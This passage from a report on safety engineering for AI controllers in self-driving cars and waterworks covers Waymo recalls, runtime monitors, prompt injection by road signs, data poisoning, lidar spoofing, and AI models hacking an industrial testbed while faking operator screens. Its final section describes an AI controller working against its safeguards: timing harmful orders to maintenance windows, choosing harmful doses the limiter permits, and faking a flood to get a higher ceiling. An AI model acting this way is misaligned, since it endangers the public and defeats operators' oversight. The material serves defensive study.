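The intervals come from a Poisson calculation on these counts that treats the human rate as exact, so they cover only chance, not uncertainty in the human rate. For injuries, Waymo raises the human figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without this correction, the expected number would be about 700 and the reduction about 74%. The airbag figures show an 82% reduction without any such correction, so the correction cannot explain most of the difference.

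An earlier peer-reviewed analysis of 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. It found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmarks, with a 95% interval of 87% to 99%. Waymo's latest figures show a much smaller advantage in rear-end crashes, with 88 injury crashes against 169 expected. These counts include crashes regardless of fault, including those where a person drove into a Waymo from behind.

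The comparison group includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and old cars. That group is suitable for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace average traffic, but it sets a lower standard than careful drivers in new cars would. Insurance claims allow a somewhat stricter comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for people driving the latest generation of cars. Newer cars therefore account for little of the gap. The study does not isolate sober, attentive drivers, and Waymo took part in it.

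Deaths are still too rare to compare self-driving systems with human drivers. The American average is roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, so a system would need to drive some 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does better. Waymo considers its mileage too small to compare deaths separately and counts them together with serious injuries.

The figures also cover only a particular kind of driving. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars keep to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, and the human benchmark leaves out freeways. The 95% therefore can't be assumed to hold on a snowy motorway. Nor does a low crash rate imply a low rate of misjudgment, because many errors, such as passing a stopped school bus when no child is crossing, don't cause a crash and so don't appear in the table.

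### One error in 3,067 cars

American drivers have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began to slow or stop for such buses and then drive on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the regulator, traces the error to a software release dated 20 August. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. The cars already had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way.

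Neither feature looks dangerous alone, but together they produced the same defect in all 3,067 cars. Waymo learned of 12 police citations in under two months, but knew of no collisions. NHTSA (2025) noted on opening its investigation that the system had passed 100 million miles that July, but those miles could not have exposed an error that the August release introduced. Because the cars ran identical software, the regulator inferred from one incident and a fleet covering about two million miles a week that other cars had probably done the same.

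Waymo installed a correction in every affected car between 5 and 17 November 2025, but the problem persisted a year later. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is examining whether the correction was adequate, because most of the known violations happened after it was installed.

At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Five human drivers passed the same bus. Correcting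 the prediction software would not have prevented the Waymo car's error. Engineers who retest only for the cause of the last error can easily miss another cause of the same unsafe command.

### Keeping the controller where it works

Test results apply only to conditions like those tested, so one defence is to use the controller only in such conditions. Engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain. For a robotaxi, they might include certain streets, speeds and kinds of weather.

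Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones shows that a limit's effectiveness depends on how the designer draws it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times in April 2026, five of them on one day. Waymo restricted freeway driving in Phoenix, but on 18 May seven of its cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The American Bazaar (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the software had failed to recognise the zone, had given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo stopped all freeway driving on 19 May.

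In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and began installing software meant to detect and avoid closed construction zones, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of the official recall record. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury.

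California then barred the cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The order took effect on 11 November through a change to Waymo's permit. The company also took its cars off freeways in its other markets, where the order did not apply (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

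A rule against entering construction zones relies on the car recognising a construction zone, which it had failed to do. A rule against driving on freeways needs only a map and the car's position, but it also prevents many harmless trips. Limits that do not depend on the controller's judgment usually have this drawback. The limit has to be tighter where the system is weak, and it has to cover a broader and simpler category than the weakness itself.

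Some changes in conditions do not appear on a map, so the system needs a way to detect unfamiliar inputs. A simple detector compares each new set of readings with the training records and raises an alarm if even the closest record is very different. Another method trains several models separately and checks whether they disagree. At the waterworks, either method might detect that the flood lies outside the plant's records and hand the dosing to an operator.

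Choosing how sensitive to make the alarm is difficult. The example plant takes readings once a minute, or 1,440 times a day. If the detector wrongly rejects one normal reading in a thousand, operators will answer a false alarm more than once a day, and may start to dismiss every alarm. A less sensitive detector will miss more real changes. Even a good detector would probably have missed the school-bus error, because a stopped bus is an ordinary sight and the cars often stopped for it correctly before moving off. An alarm is also useful only if the response to it is right, and in Austin the car stopped and asked for help but received the wrong answer.

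### Taking over before the last moment

Runtime assurance is designed for systems whose complex controller will sometimes be wrong. A monitor continually checks the system's state and, when that state nears a boundary, hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. The simpler controller need not drive well as long as it does one thing reliably, such as braking in a straight line. Feng and colleagues recommend runtime assurance and hardware safeguards for AI systems that act physically.

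The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still succeed. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, let v be the speed, b the braking that the simple controller can achieve, T the delay before the brakes bite, and m a margin. The complex controller may be making its worst possible mistake during the delay, which is to accelerate at the car's maximum rate, a. The monitor should therefore take over as soon as the distance to the obstacle falls to

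vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² ÷ 2b + m.

The first two terms give the distance covered during the delay, and the third gives the braking distance from the speed reached by then. For example, a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) with a delay of 0.3 seconds, a maximum acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, a braking deceleration of 6 metres per second squared and a margin of 2 metres. It covers 6.1 metres during the delay and reaches 20.9 metres per second, then needs 36.4 metres to stop. With the margin, the takeover distance is about 45 metres.

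| Speed | Takeover distance, dry road (b = 6) | Takeover distance, wet road (b = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 15 m | 25 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 45 m | 81 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 91 m | 170 m |

Tripling the speed makes the stopping distance about six times as long, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The sensors' range must be at least that long.

The guarantee can fail if the numbers in the formula are wrong. If the monitor assumes a dry road and the road is wet, it takes over 45 metres from the obstacle when it needed 81. In the worst case, the car then hits the obstacle at about 14 metres per second, or 52 km/h, even though a verified controller is braking as hard as it can. Friction is one of the quantities an image may not reveal, so a cautious designer assumes a low value and accepts that the car will sometimes brake earlier than necessary.

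The distance must also be measured to the end of the stretch of road that the sensors can confirm is clear, which may be much closer than the nearest obstacle they have detected. If a parked SUV hides everything beyond 10 metres, a car with the same brakes and delay can stop in time only from about 9 metres per second (33 km/h) or less, with no margin. A faster car that starts braking only when the child appears will not stop in time. If the monitor uses the same faulty perception as the main controller, it will share the error. Separate sensors can reduce this kind of common-cause failure.

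### Filtering commands

Taking over is abrupt, and sudden braking has its own risks in traffic. An action filter intervenes more gently by changing an unsafe command as little as possible. The limiter at the example waterworks is a simple action filter that cuts only the orders above its ceiling.

A control barrier function provides a more flexible filter. It is a number, h, that engineers define to be positive when the system is safely inside its limits and zero at the boundary. The filter lets h shrink, but only slowly when it is already small. For the braking car, ignoring the delay, h can be the distance left over after a full stop:

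h = distance − m − v² ÷ 2b.

Suppose the filter allows h to fall by at most half its current value per second. The rule then works out to a ceiling on acceleration of

b × (0.5h ÷ v − 1).

The filter restricts the AI controller gradually as the car nears an obstacle. On a dry road at 20 metres per second, with an obstacle 100 metres ahead, the ceiling on acceleration is 3.7 metres per second squared. The car cannot accelerate that hard, so the filter changes nothing. At 60 metres the ceiling is −2.3, so the car must brake gently whatever the AI orders. At 40 metres it is −5.3, which is close to full braking.

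Feng and colleagues propose measuring a system's controllability partly by how often it satisfies such a barrier. They also stress that filters on a language model's words do not verify that an action respects physical limits. A language model that directs a robot therefore needs a filter on its plans or commands.

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) tested a safety filter called RoboGuard in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*. RoboGuard starts from general safety rules written by people. A separate language model applies these rules to the robot's surroundings and writes them in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never enter this room" or "do this only after that". A conventional algorithm then compares the robot's plan with these statements and changes the plan where they conflict, keeping as much of it as possible. In simulation and on a real robot,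 the filter cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92% to below 2.5%, without reducing performance on safe plans.

The unsafe plans in this experiment came from attackers' prompts, so the experiment measured protection against manipulation. The filter probably also protects against some misjudgments, since it checks the plan and not the reason for it, but the experiment does not show how many. Attackers ask for something plainly forbidden, such as hurting a person, whereas an honest error may break no written rule. An error may also come from a mistake about where the person is standing, which a filter using the same map will not catch. The step that writes the rules for each scene also relies on a language model, which can misjudge the scene. The algorithm guarantees only that the plan obeys the rules this step produces.

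### Releasing in stages and stopping safely

Staged deployment limits how much harm an undiscovered error can do. A company installs new software in a few cars, watches them, and widens the release if nothing goes wrong.

Testing a release on a small part of the fleet first is a good way to catch frequent errors, but it often misses rare ones, which then reach the full fleet. Suppose a release causes one dangerous error per million miles, in a fleet that drives two million miles a week. By the 3/n rule, the company needs three million miles to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. The whole fleet covers that distance in a week and a half, but a trial group of 1% would need 150 weeks. The trial must also include the conditions that matter. A trial during the summer holidays, for example, would involve hardly any school buses.

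When the other defences detect a problem, the system needs a safe state, which is a condition it can enter without causing harm. For a car, this could be stopped off the road. Stopping in a freeway lane is less safe, but on a bridge or in a tunnel there may be no better option within reach. Designers have to work out how the car would reach a safe state on each part of the journey before it sets off, which is another reason to restrict where it may drive.

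The waterworks can't stop safely the way a car can pull over, because cutting off the supply is itself a hazard. Holding the last good dose is safe for a while if the river is steady, but not during a flood. The best available fallback is probably to hold the dose, call an operator and supply water from the tanks while the operator responds. This works only if the plant still has staff who can set a dose by hand.

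Leaving a safe state deserves as much care as entering one. In the school-bus error, Waymo's cars stopped but then left too soon. Rivers describes a second, similar recall in November 2026, in which the cars did not stay stopped when police signalled them to by hand. A sensible rule is to require stronger evidence for moving off than for staying put, particularly when waiting would only cause a delay. Under such a rule, one remote worker's mistaken "No" might not have been enough for a car to move off while its own cameras still showed the stop arms.

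### When ordinary safety engineering is enough

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend ordinary safety engineering for an AI's mistakes because no adversary is involved. The argument is strong when sediment coats a sensor at the example waterworks, since sediment does not build up faster when the limiter is out of service.

The argument holds when the tests resemble later use, the protections fail independently of the errors, and someone can correct an error before it does much harm. All of these conditions are harder to meet when AI systems act quickly and run as identical copies, even without an adversary.

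A fast controller leaves less time for correction and makes more decisions. Suppose the limiter fails once in every thousand times the plant needs it. If a human operator gives one excessive order a year, an overdose gets through about once in a thousand years. The AI gives an order every minute, or 525,600 a year. If one in 10,000 is excessive, the plant needs the limiter about 53 times a year, and an overdose gets through about once in 19 years. The AI may well be more accurate per order than the operator, but the limiter that was adequate for the operator is not adequate for the AI. Engineers need to recalculate the protection when they change who sets the dose.

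Running identical copies of a model can make many plants fail at once. Consider a thousand waterworks, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious misjudgment in any year. If the errors are independent, about one plant fails each year, and its neighbours can send water by tanker. If every plant runs the same model and the same rare condition reaches all of them together, all thousand fail in the same year, about once in a thousand years. No region keeps enough tankers for that. Each plant's average failure rate is the same in both cases, so an engineer who checks only that rate will not see the difference. Real plants fall somewhere in between, because they share a model but draw water from different rivers.

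Copies also have the advantage that they can be corrected together. Waymo changed its whole fleet's behaviour around school buses in 12 days, whereas a human driver who learns to wait for them teaches nobody else. The operators of every copy can learn from one incident, provided they hear about it and act on it. For misjudgment, DeepMind's recommendation seems right as long as engineers treat the whole fleet as the unit that can fail, and count a shared software error as one fault present in thousands of places.

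The assumption that there is no adversary also needs rechecking whenever an outsider could profit from the error. Feng and colleagues observe that an unlucky reflection and a deliberate laser pulse can cause the same failure of perception. A reflection that blinds a car's laser scanner once in 100 million hours may be a tolerable risk, but someone at the roadside with a laser can try to cause the same failure every time a car passes.

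## Manipulation: how outsiders reach the controller and how to stop them

An outsider could trigger a dangerous command with a roadside laser, instructions written on a sign, false records slipped into the training data or a stolen password to an update server. These attacks enter the control loop at different places, so a defence against one may not stop the others.

### Ways into the loop

In sensor spoofing, an outsider sends a sensor a false physical signal. A GPS receiver calculates its position from satellite signals that are very faint by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them with counterfeits. A lidar, the laser scanner on many self-driving cars, measures distance by timing the reflections of its own pulses, and it can register another laser's pulse as a reflection. Feng and colleagues warn that checks on an AI's high-level plan may miss such attacks.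 For example, a plan to keep driving looks sensible if the lidar falsely shows a clear road.

An outsider can also leave the sensors alone and change the scene in front of them. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered, often only slightly, so that a model misreads it. For instance, a pattern of stickers might make a model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes spoofing, which corrupts the sensor data, from adversarial inputs, which exploit how the model interprets data. A better camera would not stop the sticker attack, because the model would still misinterpret the sharper image.

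Controllers that contain a language model are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an outsider places instructions in material that the AI reads, and the AI follows them as if its operator had given them. The material could be a road sign, a delivery note or a supplier's message. With a chatbot, the result is usually bad text. Xing and colleagues point out that a language model in a robot often writes its output in a fixed format that other software then executes, so an injected instruction can make the robot move.

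Poisoning happens earlier, when an outsider puts false examples into the data that engineers use for training. A few examples can be enough to poison a nearest-neighbour model, one of the types K-water uses. Suppose such a model predicts chlorine demand by averaging the five most similar records. An outsider adds five false records for very cold, very cloudy water, a combination the plant has never seen. If that water arrives, the model will average only the false records. A year of readings taken every minute contains 525,600 records, so the five have almost no effect on the model's average accuracy.

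Large language models can be vulnerable to small amounts of poisoned data too. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of several sizes on data that included 250 poisoned documents. These documents made even the largest model, which had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest, produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. Producing gibberish is much simpler than delivering a harmful dose at a chosen moment, so the figure of 250 may not apply to an attack on a waterworks.

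Suppliers can also let an attacker in, knowingly or not. Recorded Future (2026), a security company's report on robots, describes a reported backdoor (a hidden means of access) in a commercial robot and a critical Bluetooth flaw. Remote updates carry a similar risk on a larger scale, because anyone who gained control of the channel Waymo used to correct its school-bus error could change a whole fleet within days.

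Finally, an intruder can alter a command after it leaves the AI, or send a separate command to the actuator. The designer has to defend this part of the loop too, because protecting the model does not stop an intruder from controlling a pump this way.

### Why average test results mislead

Testing a controller on ordinary inputs measures how often it fails in ordinary use, but an attacker looks for the inputs that cause the worst failures and uses them.

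Suppose one input in a million makes a controller fail. The example waterworks takes one set of readings a minute, so its controller would fail about once every 1.9 years if the readings were independent. An attacker who tries 100 random inputs a second would need an average of 2 hours and 47 minutes to find an input that makes it fail. The chance of finding one within that time is 63%, and it reaches 95% after about 8 hours and 20 minutes.

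This calculation assumes that the tries are independent and that the attacker can recognise a failure. It also assumes that the attacker can test inputs very quickly, which usually requires a copy of the model. The expected time is much longer without one:

| How the attacker tests inputs | Rate | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| On a copy of the model | 100 a second | 2 hours 47 minutes |
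| On the running plant | 1 a minute | 1.9 years |
| By painting a sign and driving past it | 1 every 10 minutes | 19 years |

The attacker must also be able to reproduce the input at the real plant or on the real road. A failure that requires an impossible combination of temperature and flow is harmless unless someone can fake the readings.

On the other hand, a skilled attacker rarely has to search at random. Xing and colleagues note that neural networks often behave almost linearly. A linear model multiplies each pixel of an image by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If an attacker shifts each of n pixels by a tiny amount ε, always in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by

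ε × n × the average size of the weights.

Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, so their typical effect grows only with the square root of n. For an image of a million pixels, with weights of similar size, the attacker's change moves the score about a thousand times as far as random noise does. A model can pass every test on noisy images and still fail on a change too faint for a person to see.

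Calculating the right shifts requires full access to the model. Xing and colleagues call this a white-box attack and distinguish it from a black-box attack, in which the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the results. Keeping the model private therefore gives some protection, but not enough to rely on, because attackers can steal a model or train an imitation.

The 3/n rule does not apply here, because an attacker's inputs do not arise in the same way as the test inputs. Once an attacker has found an input that makes the controller fail and can reproduce it, the failure rate during the attack may be close to 100%.

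### Experiments on cars, drones and robots

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) shows that spoofing works on moving vehicles. The researchers built equipment that finds a passing car's lidar, tracks it and aims a laser at it to erase an obstacle from its view. On real hardware, with the car travelling at 60 km/h, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time and kept working until the car was 20 metres away. Braking at 6 metres per second squared on a dry road, a car at that speed needs about 23 metres to stop, so a car relying on lidar alone would detect the obstacle too late to stop.

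The attack required specialised equipment and, for newer lidars, knowledge of when they scan, so a casual vandal could not carry it out. But the experiment is evidence that motion alone does not protect a car from lasers.

An attacker needs only a printed sign to inject a prompt into a model that interprets images and text together. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to find effective wording for such signs and also varied their appearance. In tests on images and in simulation, the attacks succeeded in up to 81.8% of cases against a driving model, 68.1% against a drone choosing where to land, and 95.5% against a drone system looking for a particular vehicle. *CHAI* also tested physical signs on a small robotic car, and the attack succeeded more than 87% of the time when the language model GPT-4o directed the car.

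The driving model came from research, not from a commercial robotaxi, and developers have since replaced GPT-4o with stronger models, so the success rates do not show how likely a sign is to hijack a car on the street today. The finding that attackers needed no access to the vehicle's computer or network still applies.

The RoboGuard experiments showed that typed instructions can be just as effective. The filter stopped nearly all of the unsafe plans, but an attacker who can keep trying may still get one through.

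Commercial products sometimes resist attacks that work well in a laboratory. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Ningfei Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested published attacks on the sign-reading systems of commercially sold cars. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory after detecting it.

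Memory helps a car respond to a stop sign that an attacker has tried to hide, because the car only has to detect the sign once to remember it. Suppose the car's camera takes 30 pictures during the approach, and stickers have a 95% chance of hiding the sign in each one. If the pictures are independent, the chance that the stickers hide it in all 30 is only 21%. But memory also makes fake signs more effective. A fake with just a 5% chance of fooling the camera in each picture has a 79% chance of fooling it at least once in 30. Designers therefore have to test a defence against attacks with the opposite aim as well.

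### When the attacker uses AI

In all of these experiments, the target was an AI controller. An attacker can also use AI as a tool, including against plants whose controllers contain no AI. This affects how much skill and time an attack takes, and so how many people can attempt one.

Booz Allen, a consulting and technology company, used a laboratory in Virginia to test whether AI models could attack industrial systems. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a mock factory with hundreds of devices, including real industrial controllers, a motor drive and a robot arm. The testers gave the AI models the network boundaries but no engineering documents, and the models met all eight objectives. In the last test, a model found the robot arm, took administrative control of it and moved it.

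In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The test's rules required the models to pause for human approval before any physical action, so this figure is not the time it took to move the arm.

The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own communication protocols, as a skilled engineer might. In one test, a model found a single gateway with live, logged-in connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. The model recognised that it could send those controllers commands while showing operators false information on their screens. Firewalls and other defences slowed the models down or flagged unusual activity, but the models often found another route.

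This is stronger evidence of how little effort an attack takes than of how likely it is to succeed. The eight out of eight refers to objectives met, not successful attempts, and the 16 minutes comes from one laboratory run. Booz Allen also sells a product to counter AI-run attacks, so it benefits if customers find the results alarming. Still, a single run combined work that used to take several specialists days, so small waterworks that were once too much trouble to attack may now be worth attacking.

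Other tests had more mixed results. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Frenos asked ten AI models to plan attacks on industrial systems. Three produced successful plans in roughly 90% of attempts, but three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. The strongest American open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, succeeded 5.2% of the time, compared with 36.2% for the strongest foreign one. The models were given information about possible targets and only had to plan, which is easier than carrying out an attack. But Frenos used fairly simple software to guide them, and better tools might have raised their scores.

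According to Pogorelec, the security company Dragos reported in May 2026 that an attacker had used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to explore the networks of several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a management interface in the water sector as a route towards industrial equipment. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. The AI reduced the time and expertise needed to find a target, but it did not invent any new kind of exploit.

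For an AI-run waterworks, the most worrying detail in the Booz Allen tests may be the false screens. The staff at Oldsmar noticed the change at once and had hours to spare. An intruder who can alter both the dose and the display can hide the change until those hours have passed. Operators then need another way to check the water, such as testing a sample by hand.

### Proving who sent a message

Authentication protects commands on their way from the controller to the actuator. The sender calculates a short code from the command, a running counter and a secret key, and sends it with the command. The receiver has the same key and repeats the calculation. If an intruder changes 20 grams of chlorine to 90 on the way, the codes no longer match and the receiver rejects the command. The counter prevents a replay, in which someone records a genuine command for 90 grams during a flood and sends it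 again on a dry day.

Authentication identifies the sender but does not check whether the command is sensible. If faked readings lead the AI to order 90 grams, the order still carries a valid code. An intruder who steals the key can also produce valid codes. Many older industrial devices cannot check codes, and replacing them is expensive, so a plant may have to put a small authenticating device in front of each one.

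To protect updates from tampering, the supplier signs each one digitally with a private key, and the vehicle or plant installs only updates with a valid signature. An outsider who intercepts the download then can't get an altered version installed, but someone who has broken into the supplier can still alter the update before it is signed. Installing an update in a few vehicles first gives engineers a chance to notice a malicious change, but an attacker can program the change to stay dormant until the whole fleet has it. Vehicles and plants also have to refuse old versions with known flaws, because those versions still have valid signatures.

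### Comparing different sensors

Sensors that measure different things can expose a false reading. When the intruder at the example waterworks fakes a flood, the limiter holds the dose to 5 milligrams per litre. If the demand were 8, as the faked readings suggest, no chlorine would remain. But a separate sensor after the dosing point measures a residual of 4, which is possible only if the demand is 1. The two readings cannot both be right, so the plant can raise an alarm and call an operator.

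To avoid the alarm, the intruder must also falsify the second sensor. This takes little extra work if both sensors send their readings over the same network, so they should have separate wiring and different operating principles. Similarly, a car's radar can detect an obstacle that a laser has hidden from its lidar.

A patient attacker can also stay within the tolerance of a cross-check. Suppose a car compares its GPS position with the distance its wheels have covered, and allows a difference of 0.2 metres per second because neither measurement is exact. An attacker who shifts the GPS position sideways by 0.1 metres per second does not trigger an alarm. After 30 seconds the error is 3 metres, almost the width of a lane. Comparing the total difference over a longer period would help, but ordinary measurement errors accumulate too. Checking the position against lane markings with cameras works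 better, as long as the markings are visible.

When the sensors disagree, the car still has to determine which to rely on. If it brakes every time, an outsider can stop it in traffic by causing a disagreement.

### Limiting what an intruder can reach

Network separation divides a plant into zones and allows only necessary traffic between them, so an intruder in the office network should not be able to send messages to the chlorine pump. This can fail when an intruder takes over a permitted link. In the Booz Allen tests, the gateway was such a link, and whoever took it over could use all 14 of its live connections at once. Booz Allen's *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack* (2026) recommends assuming that an attacker is already inside and trusting no device or account automatically. At a waterworks, this could mean that the gateway has to prove its identity again for each important command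 and has no access to devices it does not need.

A one-way link is stronger because it relies on hardware. At its simplest, it is an optical cable with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The waterworks can use it to send sensor readings to outside analysts, whose computers cannot send anything back. It works well for an AI that only monitors the plant or advises staff. But an AI that sets the dose must send commands, so it has to be on the plant's side of the link. Engineers then need another route for updates, such as a memory stick, which an attacker can try to infect.

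Minimal permissions restrict what the AI itself may do. The dosing model needs to read certain sensors and write one number, the dose. It does not need to change the limiter's ceiling or read maintenance records that contain passwords. Without these permissions, the model cannot raise the ceiling, even if it tries to follow the instruction in the supplier's message. CISA's guidance on AI in industrial control, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, lists bypasses of safety processes among the risks.

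Permissions do not prevent harm from actions they allow. An outsider who cannot raise the ceiling can still try to make the AI order 10 grams, which leaves no chlorine in the water on a normal day. Preventing this requires another defence, such as a minimum dose or an independent measurement of the chlorine residual.

### Training data and adversarial testing

To control the training data, engineers first need to know where each record came from and who could have changed it. They can store the data where few people can write to it, keep a cryptographic fingerprint that reveals later changes, and compare a sample with independent laboratory results. These measures would probably catch someone who edits a year of records, but they are less likely to catch five false records about unusual water, because there may be no genuine measurements to compare them with. The fingerprint also can't reveal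 records that were already false when the engineers took it.

Predictions for rare conditions can rest on a handful of examples, so the plant could also disregard the model's prediction and hand control to an operator when the five nearest records all come from a single day or a single source. This would sometimes be unnecessary, but an operator's judgment is most valuable when the water is unusual.

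Adversarial testing means hiring people, or running AI systems, to attack the controller before an outsider does. It can find weaknesses that ordinary tests miss, and engineers can add the successful attacks to the training data. The testers should know how the defences work, since a real attacker may find out. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the developers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

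A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. It may mean that the controller is secure or that the testers ran out of time or ideas. Testers also tend to use attacks they already know. A single round of testing before installation is not enough for a controller that will be in service for years.

### Why prompt injection resists a complete fix

Database programmers once had a similar problem. Attackers typed commands into form fields meant for names, and the database executed them. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the name separately, so the database never treats a name as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. They receive the operator's instructions and the supplier's message as one sequence of text, and any part of it can influence their output.

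Developers can mark untrusted text and train a model to ignore instructions inside it. This reduces successful attacks, but the model learns this from examples, and attackers can look for wording that the examples did not cover. A second model that filters incoming text has the same weakness. If a filter catches 99% of attacks and attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

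Some jobs also require an AI to obey text from strangers. A self-driving car has to follow a handwritten "bridge out" sign, because ignoring all such signs would be dangerous. But the car cannot tell from the wording whether the person who put up the sign had the authority to do so. It could check the sign against a road authority's digitally signed list of closures, but the list may be hours out of date after an accident.

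The most dependable approach is therefore to assume that some injections will succeed and limit what they can achieve. At the example waterworks, one model could read suppliers' messages without access to the controls. It would pass on a single number, the strength of the chlorine solution, and ordinary software would reject any value outside 10% to 15%. Injected instructions could still make the model report the wrong number. If it reported 10% when the true strength was 15%, a pump set to deliver 20 grams a minute would deliver 30, and the residual would rise from 1 to 2 milligrams per litre. If it reported 15% when the true strength was 10%, the pump would deliver about 13 grams a minute and the residual would fall to 0.33. Both residuals are within the limits of 0.2 and 4, so under normal conditions the water would still be safe to drink even if an outsider completely controlled the reported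 number.

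## Active attack: planning for an AI that works against its safeguards

When an outsider fakes a reading or hides instructions in a supplier's message, engineers can look for the way in and close it. An AI that attacks its own safeguards already has access to the plant's sensors and pump, and its orders don't raise suspicion because it normally sends them as part of its job.

### The controller as an insider

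An AI that works against its safeguards is in much the same position as a malicious employee. Shah and colleagues plan for such an AI with two lines of defence. They try to train a model that has no harmful goals. In case the training fails, they also limit the model's access and monitor what it does, as an employer would with an employee it did not trust.

| | Outside intruder | Malicious employee | AI controller |
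|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Has to break in, and may leave traces | Comes with the job | Comes with the job |
| Harmful orders | May come from an unusual account or at an unusual hour | Look like ordinary work | Look like ordinary work, and may come every minute |
| Accomplices | Can recruit freely | Risks exposure by asking a colleague | May have copies with the same tendencies |
| Investigation | May never be found | Can refuse to answer | Engineers can rerun a copy on recorded inputs |
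| Removal | Close the route and change the passwords | Dismiss the employee | Withdraw every copy |

An insider can also wait until a safeguard is out of service. Suppose engineers at the example waterworks shut off the limiter for eight hours of maintenance a year. A misjudged order given at a random time has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of falling within those hours. For a harmful order from a hostile controller that can read the maintenance schedule, the chance is close to 1. The simplest precaution is for an operator to disconnect the AI and set the doses by hand whenever the limiter is off.

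The designer should assume that the AI knows how the limiter works. A general-purpose model may have learned from the manufacturer's manual during training, and it may find the plant's own settings in the files it uses. It can then choose a harmful order that the limiter allows, such as the 10 grams that leave no chlorine in the water on a normal day.

An AI controller may not have to attack the limiter, because it can ask for a higher ceiling. If it reports a flood, engineers may raise the ceiling themselves. They should first confirm the flood with a reading that does not pass through the AI.

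### Whether an attack needs intent

Wang and colleagues define active attack by behaviour rather than motive. Under their definition, an AI attacks a safeguard whenever it acts to get past it, whether it is trying to poison a town or to finish a task. However, they assume the worst possible motive when they set the conditions that a defence must survive.

Shah and colleagues' category of misalignment instead requires the AI to cause harm knowingly, but they use "knowingly" very broadly. It covers a model that acts on an instinctive bias it picked up in training, and one that learned in training to believe some harmful action is good. The AI need not try to hide anything. A much stricter reading would require the AI to have a harmful goal of its own, which seems to be what many people mean when they ask whether an AI has "gone rogue".

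The behavioural reading is the right one for building a safeguard, because the limiter has to withstand any attempt to raise its ceiling, whatever the reason. With this reading, operators can also make it a rule to disconnect the AI as soon as it tries to change the limiter. If they had to establish the AI's purpose first, it would still control the chlorine while they investigated. The drawback is that they will sometimes disconnect a useful controller over a harmless workaround.

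The AI's reason for attacking matters more when engineers decide how to fix the problem. In the flood example, the ceiling stays at 50 grams, and no dose that the limiter allows leaves any chlorine in the water. An AI with strict instructions to keep the residual above 0.2 milligrams per litre cannot follow them without getting past the limiter. Engineers can remove this reason for an attack by letting the AI report that a limit is blocking the necessary dose and hand over to an operator. That would not help against an AI that wanted to cause harm, because it could ignore the option.

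### The agent incidents of 2026

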